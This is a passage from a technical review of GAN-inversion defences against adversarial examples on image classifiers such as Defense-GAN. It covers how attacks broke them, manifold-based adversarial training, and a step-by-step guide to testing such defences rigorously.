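This probably happened because the attack had made the smallest change that fooled the classifier. Such an image lies just across the decision boundary, so a small reconstruction error can move it back. A typical clean image lies further from the boundary and keeps its label after an error of the same size.

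They then attacked the real defence using BPDA with the identity function, adding a penalty on the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. Accuracy fell to 55% with perturbations of up to 0.0051 in their per-pixel units (an ℓ2 length of about 4). Of the nine defences they examined from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

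The linear generator G(z) = Wz suggests why BPDA worked only partly. If v is the classifier's gradient at the reconstruction, the true gradient of the whole system is WWᵀv, the part of v that lies in the generator's range. BPDA uses v itself, which still points uphill because vᵀWWᵀv is never negative. But projection removes the part of each step that lies outside the range. If v points in a random direction, only about 36% of each step's length affects the reconstruction, as with the random noise in the earlier example, and the rest uses up the attack budget without effect.

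Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) likewise warn in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that BPDA can be weaker against procedures with many iterations. The 55% was therefore only an upper limit on Defense-GAN's robust accuracy. The same is true of the 79% that *Invert and Defend* later reported for its own BPDA attack.

### Searching the range while averaging over noise

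Carlini presented Defense-GAN as an open challenge in a 2018 conference talk. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, solved it by combining a search of the range with expectation over transformation. For a clean image x, their attack looks for the code z that maximises

average over n of M(G(z) + n), subject to ‖G(z) − x‖ ≤ 4.0.

M is the classifier's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the right one. The vector n is random noise with a fixed length σ, which stands in for the errors of Defense-GAN's search. The attack works as follows:

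1. Invert the clean image to get a starting code.
2. Generate G(z), add 100 different noise vectors to it, and average M over the 100 results.
3. Change z to raise this average, and adjust a penalty that keeps G(z) within the distance limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, restart several times, and submit the image with the highest average.

If the average is high, the classifier mislabels G(z) and most images near it, so the search can miss its target by a moderate distance and still return a mislabelled image.

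Replacing the search with noise also greatly reduces the computation the attack needs. With 200 steps and ten restarts, one run of Defense-GAN takes 2,000 gradient steps, so averaging over 100 real runs would take 200,000 gradient steps for every step of the attack. The noise version needs one pass through the generator and 100 through the classifier.

| Defense-GAN settings | Attack | Accuracy |
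|---|---|---|
| 20,000 steps, 20 restarts | BPDA | 55% |
| 20,000 steps, 20 restarts | Range search, σ = 0.5 | 3% |
| 200 steps, 10 restarts | Range search, σ from 1 to 3.5 | 5% |

The last row uses the settings that Samangouei and colleagues recommended. Reconstructions vary more from run to run after only 200 steps, so Jalal and colleagues tried six values of σ for each image. Because the defence is random, repeated attempts give the attacker more chances to succeed by luck, so accuracy might be somewhat above 5% with a single attempt per image.

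Athalye and colleagues give 0.0051 as the maximum distance for their successful attacks, whereas Jalal and colleagues call it the average and say they adopted it as their maximum. Either way, Jalal and colleagues' attack had no larger a distance limit than Athalye and colleagues' attack, which left 55% accuracy. It also started from the original test images, so the result does not depend on choosing convenient ones.

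### How large the perturbations were

The per-pixel figures are ℓ2 lengths divided by 784, the number of pixels, so the limit of 0.0051 corresponds to a length of 0.0051 × 784 = 4.0. Athalye and colleagues describe the figures as root-mean-square distortion normalised by the number of pixels, which is easy to misread. An ordinary root mean square divides the length by √784 = 28, which would make the limit only 0.14. However, they give one distance in both forms, 0.0019 and 1.45, which shows that they divided by 784. Jalal and colleagues' formula does the same.

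| Perturbation on MNIST | Per-pixel figure | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Average needed to fool the undefended classifier | 0.0019 | 1.45 |
| Average needed to fool a perfect projection | 0.0027 | 2.1 |
| Limit in the attacks on the real Defense-GAN | 0.0051 | 4.0 |
| Most that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 permits | 0.0107 | 8.4 |

An ℓ2 budget of 4.0 is large for MNIST. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) uses 1.5, Thaker and colleagues use 2.0, and Jalal and colleagues test their own classifiers at 1.5 and 2.5. In the MNIST experiments of *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019), adversarial training no longer converged above 3.8. Mądry and colleagues show examples with a budget of 4.5 and say these could confuse even a person.

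Some of the images that fooled Defense-GAN may therefore look ambiguous, and a person might not give them their original label. *Invert and Defend* offers similar evidence. Its attacks on the classifier alone mainly changed the background around the digit, while attacks on the whole system had to erase parts of the strokes. The accuracies of 3% and 5% also don't show how well Defense-GAN would do at a budget of 1.5 or 2.

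However, Samangouei and colleagues reported 92% to 99% accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack in the same norm with no limit on the perturbation's length. A successful attack of length 4.0 therefore refutes their result.

The comparison with their ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is less direct. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 4.0 is less than half as long as the longest within that budget, and spread evenly it would change each pixel by only 0.14. But it could also turn 16 pixels from black to white, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. Success at an ℓ2 length of 4.0 therefore does not prove that the attack would work within the ℓ∞ budget. The white-box claim of 96% to 99% at that budget looks doubtful anyway, because *Invert and Defend* measured only 83% for Defense-GAN under an FGSM attack that ignored the defence.

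### Why better convergence does not make the defence safer

Defense-GAN's imprecise search accidentally protected it in part. Accuracy was 55% under BPDA, compared with 0% for a perfect projection, because the search failed to reproduce the attacker's image. A search that converges better would reproduce that image more accurately.

Thaker and colleagues' convergence theorem for plain inversion assumes that the generator can reproduce the input exactly. Almost no real photograph meets this assumption, but an on-range adversarial example always does, because the attacker made it with the generator. If the theorem's other conditions also hold, the search converges linearly to the attacker's image. In the earlier example, where the squared error was multiplied by 0.79 at each step, the distance to the attacker's code would fall below a hundred-thousandth of its initial value within 100 steps,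 and the classifier would receive almost exactly the image the attacker intended.

The optimisation shortfall τ then goes to zero, but robust accuracy approaches that of perfect projection, which is zero if the attacker's perturbation budget is large enough. The proof guarantees that the defence finds the closest image in the generator's range, but not that the classifier labels it correctly.

Jalal and colleagues' results fit this account. Noise of length 0.5 was enough to defeat the long search, whereas they tried lengths of 1 to 3.5 against the short one. The final accuracies of 3% and 5% are too close to show that the long search is less robust, particularly since the attacks differed.

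These results show that an imprecise search does not make the defence robust, because the protection almost disappeared once the attacker allowed for the search's errors. Deliberately making the search worse would also reduce accuracy on clean images. A better search still helps reconstruct clean images, but protection against these attacks has to come from reducing the number of images in the generator's range that the classifier mislabels. Jalal and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier on such images, a method they call the Robust Manifold Defense.

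### Pairs of faces that fooled only the classifier

Jalal and colleagues also attacked a classifier that identifies gender in CelebA photographs. They searched for two codes, z and z', rather than starting from a real image. They wanted the codes to produce almost identical images with labels as different as possible, and set a target of 2.46 for the squared distance between the images, or about 0.0002 per colour value. After 10,000 steps, 93% of the pairs were close enough to count, and the classifier gave the two images different labels in 57% of these.

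Jalal and colleagues write that none of these pairs received different labels from the full system, which inverts each image before classifying it, and they attribute this to imperfections in the projection. However, a table in their paper lists 0% accuracy under this attack for the classifier with inversion. The table may assume a perfect projection, since they describe the attack as also controlling what the search returns, but they do not reconcile the two statements. They cite Athalye and colleagues as confirmation that the pairs fail, although that group tested Defense-GAN only on MNIST.

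If the text is right, the result resembles the first MNIST attack, in which images in the generator's range fooled the classifier but not the real defence. That defence lost nearly all of its protection when Jalal and colleagues averaged over noise. The CelebA search did not include this averaging, so its failure is only weak evidence that inversion protects face classifiers.

It does not prove the opposite either. Inverting a face may introduce larger errors than inverting a digit, so a perturbation may have to be larger to survive them. The images in each pair also did not have to resemble any real photograph, whereas an attacker usually has to start from one. The pairs do show that the range of a face generator contains very similar images with different labels, so a perfect projection would be vulnerable for faces too.

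### Later defences that search at test time

Other defences have repeated Defense-GAN's mistake of relying for protection on a search that is hard to differentiate. Croce and colleagues re-evaluated nine recent defences, none of which inverts a GAN. Each runs an iterative procedure on every input, either to clean the image or to adjust the classifier. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 for eight of the defences and 2/255 for the ninth.

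All nine papers had overestimated the robustness of their defences. The largest drop in accuracy under attack was from 65.1% to 12.6%. Another method, which cleans the image by minimising a self-supervised loss and takes 518 times as long as the classifier alone, fell from 51.0% to 3.7%. Four of the defences made an already robust classifier less robust. A purifier based on a generative model raised accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, but the reported figure was 69.7%. *ADBM* (2024) found that earlier adaptive tests of a diffusion-based purifier had also been insufficient.

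According to Croce and colleagues, RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers, excludes models that optimise during inference, such as Defense-GAN. The benchmark's standardised attacks work reliably only on classifiers with useful gradients, so such a model could score highly only because the attacks failed.

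## Making the classifier robust on the generator's range

The attacks on Defense-GAN worked because its classifier mislabelled images that the generator could produce. For inversion to provide robustness, the classifier must label such images consistently. The consistency required depends on how far apart an attacker can push the reconstructions of a clean image and its attacked version.

### A condition that protects the label

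Jalal and colleagues analyse a simple model of Defense-GAN that rejects every input whose residual is above a threshold r. Suppose a clean image x and an attacked version x' both pass this check.

1. The reconstruction of the clean image, G(z), lies within r of x.
2. The attacked image x' lies within ε of x.
3. The reconstruction of the attacked image, G(z'), lies within r of x'.

The two reconstructions are at most 2r + ε apart, by the triangle inequality. If the classifier gives the same label to G(z) and to every image in the generator's range within that distance of it, the attacker cannot change the label and can only make the defence reject the image.

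This argument holds however well the search performs. If the search stops at a poor code, either the residual exceeds r and the defence rejects the input, or the reconstruction lies within r and the argument applies. This is true even if an attacker can choose which code the search returns.

The defence accepts a clean image only if the threshold r is at least as large as the image's residual, γ + τ. A convergence theorem can help by showing that the search reduces the optimisation shortfall τ, which allows a lower threshold and a shorter distance 2r + ε. But the classifier still has to keep its label across that distance, which no property of the search can ensure.

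### How demanding the condition is

The condition cannot hold around every image in the range. The range of a typical GAN generator is connected, so the label has to change somewhere between an image of a 3 and an image of an 8. The condition can hold only around the reconstructions of clean images, and only if reconstructions from different classes are more than 2r + ε apart.

MNIST classes are often less than 2r + ε apart. The average representation gap measured on MNIST was about 2.0, so a threshold of r = 2.0 would reject many clean images. With that threshold and an ℓ2 budget of ε = 1.5, 2r + ε is 5.5. Figures in *Neural Belief Reasoner* (2019) imply that the nearest image of another class is more than 5 away for 79% of MNIST training images and more than 6 away for 51%. Between 21% and 49% of the images therefore have a neighbor of another class within 5.5. Projection onto a flat range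 never moves two images further apart, so their reconstructions are probably about as close. A classifier that labels both correctly then violates the condition.

An attack on these images might still fail, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A better generator would also help by allowing a lower threshold. The distance to another class is above 4 for 96% of the images, so at the same budget a threshold of 1.25 would be low enough for most of them. To meet that threshold, the generator would need a squared error of at most about 0.002 per pixel on clean images, compared with the measured average of 0.005.

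### The Robust Manifold Defense

Jalal and colleagues' Robust Manifold Defense trains the classifier on pairs of latent codes whose images are close together but receive different outputs. Its objective is

min over θ:  μ · max ℓ(C(G(z)), C(G(z'))) + (1 − μ) · average of ℓ(y, C(x)),

where the maximum runs over all pairs of codes with ‖G(z) − G(z')‖² ≤ (2r + 2ε)². Here θ stands for the weights of the classifier C, ℓ is a loss such as cross-entropy, and μ is a number between 0 and 1 that balances the two terms. The first term measures how differently the classifier can treat two similar generated images, and needs no labels. The second is the ordinary loss on training images x with labels y. Without it, a classifier that gave every image the same output would be optimal.

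The distance contains a second ε because this version has no check on the attacked image. If a clean image is at most r from the range, an attacked image is at most r + ε from it. The path from G(z) to x to x' to G(z') therefore has length at most r + ε + (r + ε).

Jalal and colleagues argue that if the generator's range contains no adversarial pairs, there are none near real images either. But the triangle inequality shows only that two generated images lie near a real image x and its perturbed version x'. The classifier may still label x' differently from the generated image next to it. Putting inversion in front of the classifier solves this problem, because the classifier then receives only generated images. In the MNIST tests, however, the classifier receives the attacked images directly.

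Searching over latent codes is partly a practical choice, because a code has far fewer numbers than an image has pixels, which makes the search easier for the attack used in training. The pairs also don't have to resemble particular training images. With ordinary adversarial training, the classifier eventually resisted every attack on the training images, but its accuracy on attacked test images levelled off at about 90%.

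The MNIST training schedule is as follows:

1. Train a classifier for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) on PGD attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. Each attack takes 40 steps of length 0.075.
2. Search for 50 pairs of codes, using 500 updates.
3. Take one gradient step to reduce the average cross-entropy between the classifier's outputs for the two images in each pair, multiplied by 0.01.
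4. Return to ordinary PGD training for five epochs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about ten times.

This is only loosely related to the objective. The classifier takes about ten gradient steps on generated pairs, compared with about 50 more epochs on 55,000 real images. Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs move the classifier out of one local minimum, so that PGD training can find a better one. If so, higher accuracy on attacked test images is not evidence that the classifier has become consistent across the generator's range.

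### Results and limits

The table gives accuracy on attacked MNIST test images. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the classifier's output under attack.

| ℓ2 budget | PGD steps | PGD training | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 1.5 | 100 | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| 2.5 | 40 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |
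| 2.5 | 100 | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

All three classifiers were trained with a perturbation budget of 1.5. When the attack's budget was raised to 2.5, the Robust Manifold Defense lost only one point of accuracy, while the other two lost 14 and 22. The Robust Manifold Defense may really be more robust, or PGD may have failed to find the perturbations that fool it. Running PGD for more steps made almost no difference, but that shows only that PGD had stopped improving, so it may still have missed them.

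Other experiments give reason for doubt. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared several attacks on three MNIST classifiers at five ℓ2 budgets. The stronger of two PGD versions left accuracy an average of 10 points, and at worst 50 points, above the lowest value any attack achieved. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, lowered almost every published accuracy it rechecked.

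An accuracy of 95% at a budget of 2.5 is possible in principle. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) calculated how many errors are unavoidable because images of different classes lie too close together. For MNIST, they found essentially none at budgets of 1.52 and 2.0, but the best classifiers with proven robustness reached only 73% and 56% accuracy at those budgets. At 2.5, some errors are unavoidable because some images of different digits are less than 5 apart, and a classifier can give the image halfway between them only one label.

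No independent group appears to have tested the trained MNIST classifier. In *BreakDat*, a student project from May 2018, Prakash, Fernandes and Lau attacked only the inversion step, followed by an ordinary classifier. They estimated gradients by changing one pixel at a time and rerunning the inversion. A five-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 caused errors on 36% of the images, but they tried it on only 25. Single-step attacks caused errors on 19% to 25% of images, and changing one randomly chosen pixel caused errors on 18.5%, so most of the single-step errors probably came from poor reconstruction.

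The generator in the MNIST experiments was the decoder of a variational autoencoder, so the results don't show whether a GAN would work as well. The classifier can also overfit to the generator's flaws and end up guessing at random if it trains on too many generated pairs relative to real images. Jalal and colleagues tried three, five and eight epochs of PGD training between batches of pairs, and five worked best.

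Their face classifier provides more direct evidence about the range. Before this training, 57% of the close pairs that the attack found received different gender labels, compared with 22% afterwards. The average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two outputs fell from 2.47 to 0.08. The classifier had learned to change its confidence gradually between the classes. Because the range is connected, some close pairs will always fall on opposite sides of the boundary, so 22% is not necessarily a failure. The experiment does not show how many of these pairs lie near real photographs, where a change of label would matter.

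### Training only on the range

Other researchers describe similar training in terms of the image manifold, the thin set on which they assume real images lie. They use a generator's range to approximate it. On-manifold adversarial training changes the latent code of a training image to raise the classifier's loss, then trains the classifier on the result:

min over θ:  average of max ℓ(y, C(G(z + λ))),

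where the maximum runs over small changes λ to the code. Unlike the Robust Manifold Defense, this uses the label of the original image, so λ must not turn the image into another class.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided that problem by using a separate generator for each class. They used handwritten characters, Fashion-MNIST, CelebA and a synthetic dataset of letters whose manifold they knew exactly. Each synthetic letter came from one of 1,000 fonts, with a random shift, shear, scale and rotation.

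On-manifold training reduced errors on clean test images, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on datasets that the generators reproduced less well. The training did not protect against ordinary perturbations. As the number of training images grew, attacks within the generator's range succeeded less often, but ordinary PGD attacks succeeded about as often as before. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-range adversarial examples are generalisation errors, like a classifier's mistakes on new clean images. Better training data should then help an inversion-based defence too.

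Their experiments also seem to support inversion. On the synthetic letters, ordinary perturbations pointed almost straight off the manifold, and projecting an attacked image nearly always recovered the original. However, the projection fixed the font and class at their true values and searched only over the transformations, so it could not have returned a different letter, the error that matters most for a defence.

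*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) found that adversarial examples off the manifold lie much closer to the original image than those on it. If inversion removes the part of a perturbation outside the generator's range, it could therefore force an attacker to use larger perturbations.

### Training on and off the range

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, tested on-manifold training on more varied photographs. They trained a StyleGAN on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten categories, then replaced each photograph with its reconstruction, so the representation gap for the new images was zero. Their Dual Manifold Adversarial Training (DMAT) adds two losses, one for the worst perturbation of the pixels and one for the worst perturbation of the code.

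The pixel attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and the latent attack could change each number in the code by up to 0.02. The last two columns show results on the original photographs.

| Training | Clean | PGD on pixels | PGD on codes | Clean, originals | PGD on pixels, originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% | 71.1% | 37.3% |
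| Latent attacks | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Both (DMAT) | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% | 74.7% | 34.6% |

Training on latent attacks improved clean accuracy, as Stutz and colleagues had found, but gave almost no protection against pixel attacks. Training on pixel attacks gave little protection against latent ones. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) likewise concludes that ordinary adversarial training neglects on-manifold examples. DMAT kept most of both benefits and raised accuracy under attacks absent from training. Under artificial fog, for example, accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 19.8% after training on pixel attacks.

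Lin and colleagues gave the images directly to the classifier, without inversion, so the 0.3% under pixel attacks does not rule out combining latent training with inversion, which might remove the perturbations the classifier cannot handle. The 27.5% under latent attacks is more worrying for a defence, because inversion leaves on-range perturbations in place. This figure can't be compared directly with the 2r + ε condition, because the attack limits the change in the code rather than in the image.

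Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, prove that a classifier can be vulnerable to perturbations that combine movement along the manifold with movement perpendicular to it, even if neither kind of movement fools the classifier alone. Separate tests of on-range and off-range robustness are therefore not enough, and the combined defence has to be tested as a whole.

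A representation gap can also harm training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021), DMAT reached 34.1% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 44.7% for ordinary adversarial training. The paper attributes this to the GAN's inexact reconstructions. The accuracy of its own method, which perturbs both the code and the pixels of the same image, rose from 43.1% to 47.5% when a reversible flow model replaced the GAN. A flow model can reproduce every image exactly, which is useful for training, but it is not useful for purification because it also reproduces the perturbations in attacked images.

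### Newer approaches

Most recent work uses generative models to train the classifier or the purifier, but doesn't require consistent labels across the whole neighbourhood that 2r + ε defines. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) trains a small generator for each class to produce the classifier's internal features instead of images. Adversarial training then penalises attacked images whose features stray from their class's range. *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* uses an autoencoder during adversarial training to pull attacked images closer to clean ones.

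*PurSAMERE* (2026) trains the classifier on clean images and their purified versions. This teaches it to label the reconstruction of each clean image correctly, but not other nearby images in the generator's range. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (2024) keeps the classifier fixed and trains a GAN-based purifier to produce images that the classifier labels correctly under attack. In terms of the condition above, the aim is to leave fewer mislabelled images in the purifier's output.

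On-manifold training also continues to improve generalisation. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025), it improved detectors' performance on new kinds of AI-generated image much more than training on pixel attacks did. This result does not measure resistance to small perturbations.

Training alone cannot prove that the label is constant near a reconstruction, but randomised smoothing can prove something similar. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, takes the most common label, and uses the size of the majority to calculate a radius within which that label almost certainly cannot change. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) adds the noise to a generator's latent code, so the guarantee applies to images in the range. But the radius measures distance between codes, whereas the 2r + ε condition concerns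 distance between images. Two very similar images can have codes that are far apart, and the guarantee would not cover such a pair.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) adapts the noise to the directions in which the data naturally vary. The method matches ordinary smoothing at low noise levels and does much better at high ones. However, its guarantees are meant for natural variation, and the paper describes equal noise in all directions as better suited to worst-case attacks.

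## How to test an inversion defence

Unlike randomised smoothing, most inversion defences don't guarantee robustness within a given radius. The evidence for their robustness is that attacks on them failed, but attacks can also fail because they are poor. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a tester has to find attacks that lower it as far as possible.

### Why the authors' own tests are not enough

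In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences, nearly all of which had included an adaptive attack in their original papers. For each defence, they read the paper and code, looked for reasons why the original attack might have failed, and built a better one. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, using only known techniques. A common mistake in the original papers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

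Croce and colleagues also chose a separate attack for each of the nine defences they re-tested. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The last column gives this accuracy for the same classifier without the procedure that runs on each input.

| What the defence does to each input | Running time, compared with the classifier alone | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
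| Passes features through a differential equation | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects hidden activations (budget 2/255) | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Raises the loss for all classes | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises the classifier's confidence | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Purifies with a self-supervised loss | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Takes one step towards "clean" according to a discriminator | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
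| Takes several such steps | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Purifies by comparison with other images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Purifies with a score-based generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Five of the classifiers were already robust, with 49% to 67% accuracy on their own, and the added procedure improved none of them. A tester should therefore always attack the classifier alone as well, to avoid crediting the defence with the classifier's own robustness.

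No fixed procedure is enough for every defence. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. The steps below are a minimum, and a tester should also attack whatever is unusual about the defence.

### Step 1: State the claim

A testable claim specifies the dataset, the scale of the pixel values, the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. An example is "the defence achieves at least 80% accuracy on MNIST test images, with pixel values from 0 to 1, under any perturbation of ℓ2 length up to 1.5, against an attacker who knows the whole defence." The ℓ2 norm suits inversion because the search minimises ℓ2 distance. All the tests should use the same norm and budget.

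The test should assume that the attacker knows the classifier, the generator and the search settings. If each run draws new starting codes, the attacker should know their distribution but not their values. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* warns against artificially limiting the attacker's computation, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

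A claim that omits the budget, or uses a different one for each attack, fails at this step.

### Step 2: Measure the defence without an attack

The first test is accuracy on clean images. Robust accuracy cannot exceed it, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. In *Invert and Defend*, Defense-GAN labelled only 44% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its robust accuracy there could be at most 44%.

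The tester should run each clean image about ten times, with new starting codes each time. One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, a classifier based on a generative model, had a 5% to 10% chance of mislabelling a clean MNIST image on each run. An attacker could defeat it by submitting the same unaltered image until it made a mistake.

The next step is to compare the residuals on generated and real images. The residual equals the optimisation shortfall τ on the generator's own images and γ + τ on real ones, where γ is the representation gap. If the search works equally well on both, the average residual on real images minus the average on generated images estimates γ.

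If reconstruction changes the image by more than the attack budget, that is a warning sign. A change this large also makes BPDA with the identity function less reliable.

### Step 3: Attack the whole pipeline with gradients

The attack should target the search, the generator and the classifier together. Perturbations computed on the classifier alone are useful only as a baseline, and even then they can overstate the defence's accuracy. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if it cannot fool the classifier it is attacking. Croce and colleagues found that one defence was 60.9% accurate on images transferred from AutoAttack, but 52.2% accurate when they transferred a PGD variant's most harmful perturbations, including those that had not fooled the original classifier.

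There are several ways to get a gradient for the whole pipeline, and a tester should try more than one:

- **Differentiate through the purifier.** The authors of the score-based purifier in the table had used BPDA. Croce and colleagues computed its gradients directly and averaged them over 200 runs per step.
- **Shorten the search.** For a defence that takes 20 steps per image, Croce and colleagues computed perturbations on a 5-step version and then tested them on the full one.
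- **Use the intermediate images.** Against the self-supervised purifier, they averaged the classifier's gradients over the images produced along the way, which pushed all of them towards a wrong label.
- **Train a substitute.** A network that imitates the purifier can supply the gradients while the real purifier runs forwards.

The choice of gradient can decide the result. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested image compression as a purifier on ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. With the Hyperprior compressor, accuracy was 78.8% when the attack used the compressor's true gradient, 10.9% when it treated the compressor as the identity, and 1.0% when it used a trained substitute. Replacing the true gradient with random noise also left accuracy at about 79%, which showed that the true gradient contained no useful information. This comparison is an easy check for any defence.

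Two other signs of failure are single-step attacks that beat multi-step ones and accuracy that stays high as the budget grows. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. Tramèr and colleagues examined one ensemble with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that budget. The cause was a numerically unstable series of logarithms. After removing it and strengthening the attack, they reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

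### Step 4: Search the latent space

The tester searches the generator's outputs for images within the perturbation budget of a clean image that the classifier mislabels, then submits them to the real defence.

If such an image fools the classifier but not the full defence, the tester should repeat the search while averaging over noise, as Jalal and colleagues did to defeat the real Defense-GAN. The tester should also try subtracting the clean image's reconstruction from the mislabelled image and adding the difference to the clean image, which may need a smaller perturbation.

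If a conditional generator replaces the classifier, the tester can search each wrong class's range for images close to the input. The defence fails this step if those images keep their wrong label after inversion.

### Step 5: Attack without gradients

Misleading gradients cannot affect attacks that use only the defence's outputs. Square uses the class scores, and RayS uses only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries per image, RayS reduced the accuracy of the confidence-raising defence in the table from the reported 79.2% to 66.6%, the same as for the classifier alone.

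Another check, suggested by Athalye and colleagues, is to sample 100,000 or more random perturbations within the budget. At the 0.44 seconds per image that *Defense-VAE* reports for Defense-GAN, this would take about 12 hours for one image, so it is practical only for a few images.

If any of these attacks succeeds where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack was too weak. If they all fail, that is weaker evidence that the gradient attack was strong enough. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot disprove a claim of less than about 50% accuracy. Query attacks also do badly against randomised defences, because the label can change between two queries of the same image. The tester can avoid this by fixing the starting codes during the attack and drawing new ones for the final measurement.

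### Step 6: Average over the randomness

Against a random defence such as Defense-GAN, the attack should average the gradients over several runs at each step.

Averaging gradients over a defence's randomness can make an attack much stronger. ME-Net, for example, is a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 35% with BPDA alone, and to 15% when they also averaged each gradient over 40 random deletions. Restarting the attack many times is no substitute for averaging, because every restart follows equally noisy gradients.

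Averaging the finished perturbations from several attacks is no substitute for averaging gradients within one attack. Mixup Inference, which proposes a defence that blends the input with random images, averaged the perturbations from several PGD attacks and reported about 57% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients within a single attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the classifier without the defence.

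If the loss changes abruptly between neighbouring images, the attack may also need to average over small changes to the input. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 random perturbations at every step against one such defence. Its accuracy fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%, even though the classifier had undergone adversarial training.

### Step 7: Take the worst result for each image

An attacker can choose a different attack for each image, so the tester should count an image as correct only if it is classified correctly under every attack tested. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy but fool entirely different sets of images, the combined accuracy is 20%.

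If a defence is random, counting an attack as successful when any attempt produces a wrong label can exaggerate its success. If the defence makes a random mistake on 5% of runs, ten attempts will produce at least one mistake for about 40% of images, even without a perturbation. Räber and colleagues saw a similar effect when they attacked a diffusion-based purifier on 64 images. Average accuracy late in the attack was 28.1%, but only 14.1% of the images had never received a wrong label. The tester should choose the worst perturbation from one set of runs and measure its success on new runs.

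If the defence can reject inputs, the attack must also avoid rejection, and the tester should report how many clean images the defence rejects. One detector reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues changed each image until the classifier's outputs matched those for a clean image of another class. The detector then caught only 10% to 17% of attacks, and none when they also averaged over its noise.

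### Step 8: Increase the effort until nothing changes

The tester should then keep doubling the number of attack steps, restarts and runs per gradient until accuracy stops falling. Räber and colleagues' results for the compressor CRDR show how much a short attack can overestimate accuracy. At its high realism setting, CRDR adds plausible detail to replace what compression removed, while at the low setting it stays closer to the input's pixels. The perturbation budget is again 4/255.

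| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 7.7% | 19.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

A ten-step attack would have overstated accuracy under attack at high realism almost twofold. Realistic reconstructions were still harder to attack. After 400 steps, accuracy was 31% of its clean value at high realism and 17% at low realism, so higher clean accuracy does not fully explain the difference.

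Räber and colleagues argue that the extra robustness is real because the loss surface was about equally rough at both settings. But the surface was about six times as rough as for the classifier alone, so gradients may have been poor at both. They also did not search the compressor's latent space. Adding CRDR to eleven already robust classifiers made all of them less accurate.

GANs are also trained to produce realistic images, so attacks on an inversion defence may need hundreds of steps too. A realistic image can still have the wrong label, and training for realism does not prevent this.

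### Why passing the checklist proves little

Athalye and colleagues list two warning signs besides the three that Defense-GAN showed: random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and allowing larger perturbations does not make attacks more successful. They caution that the list may not cover every case, but later papers treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound.

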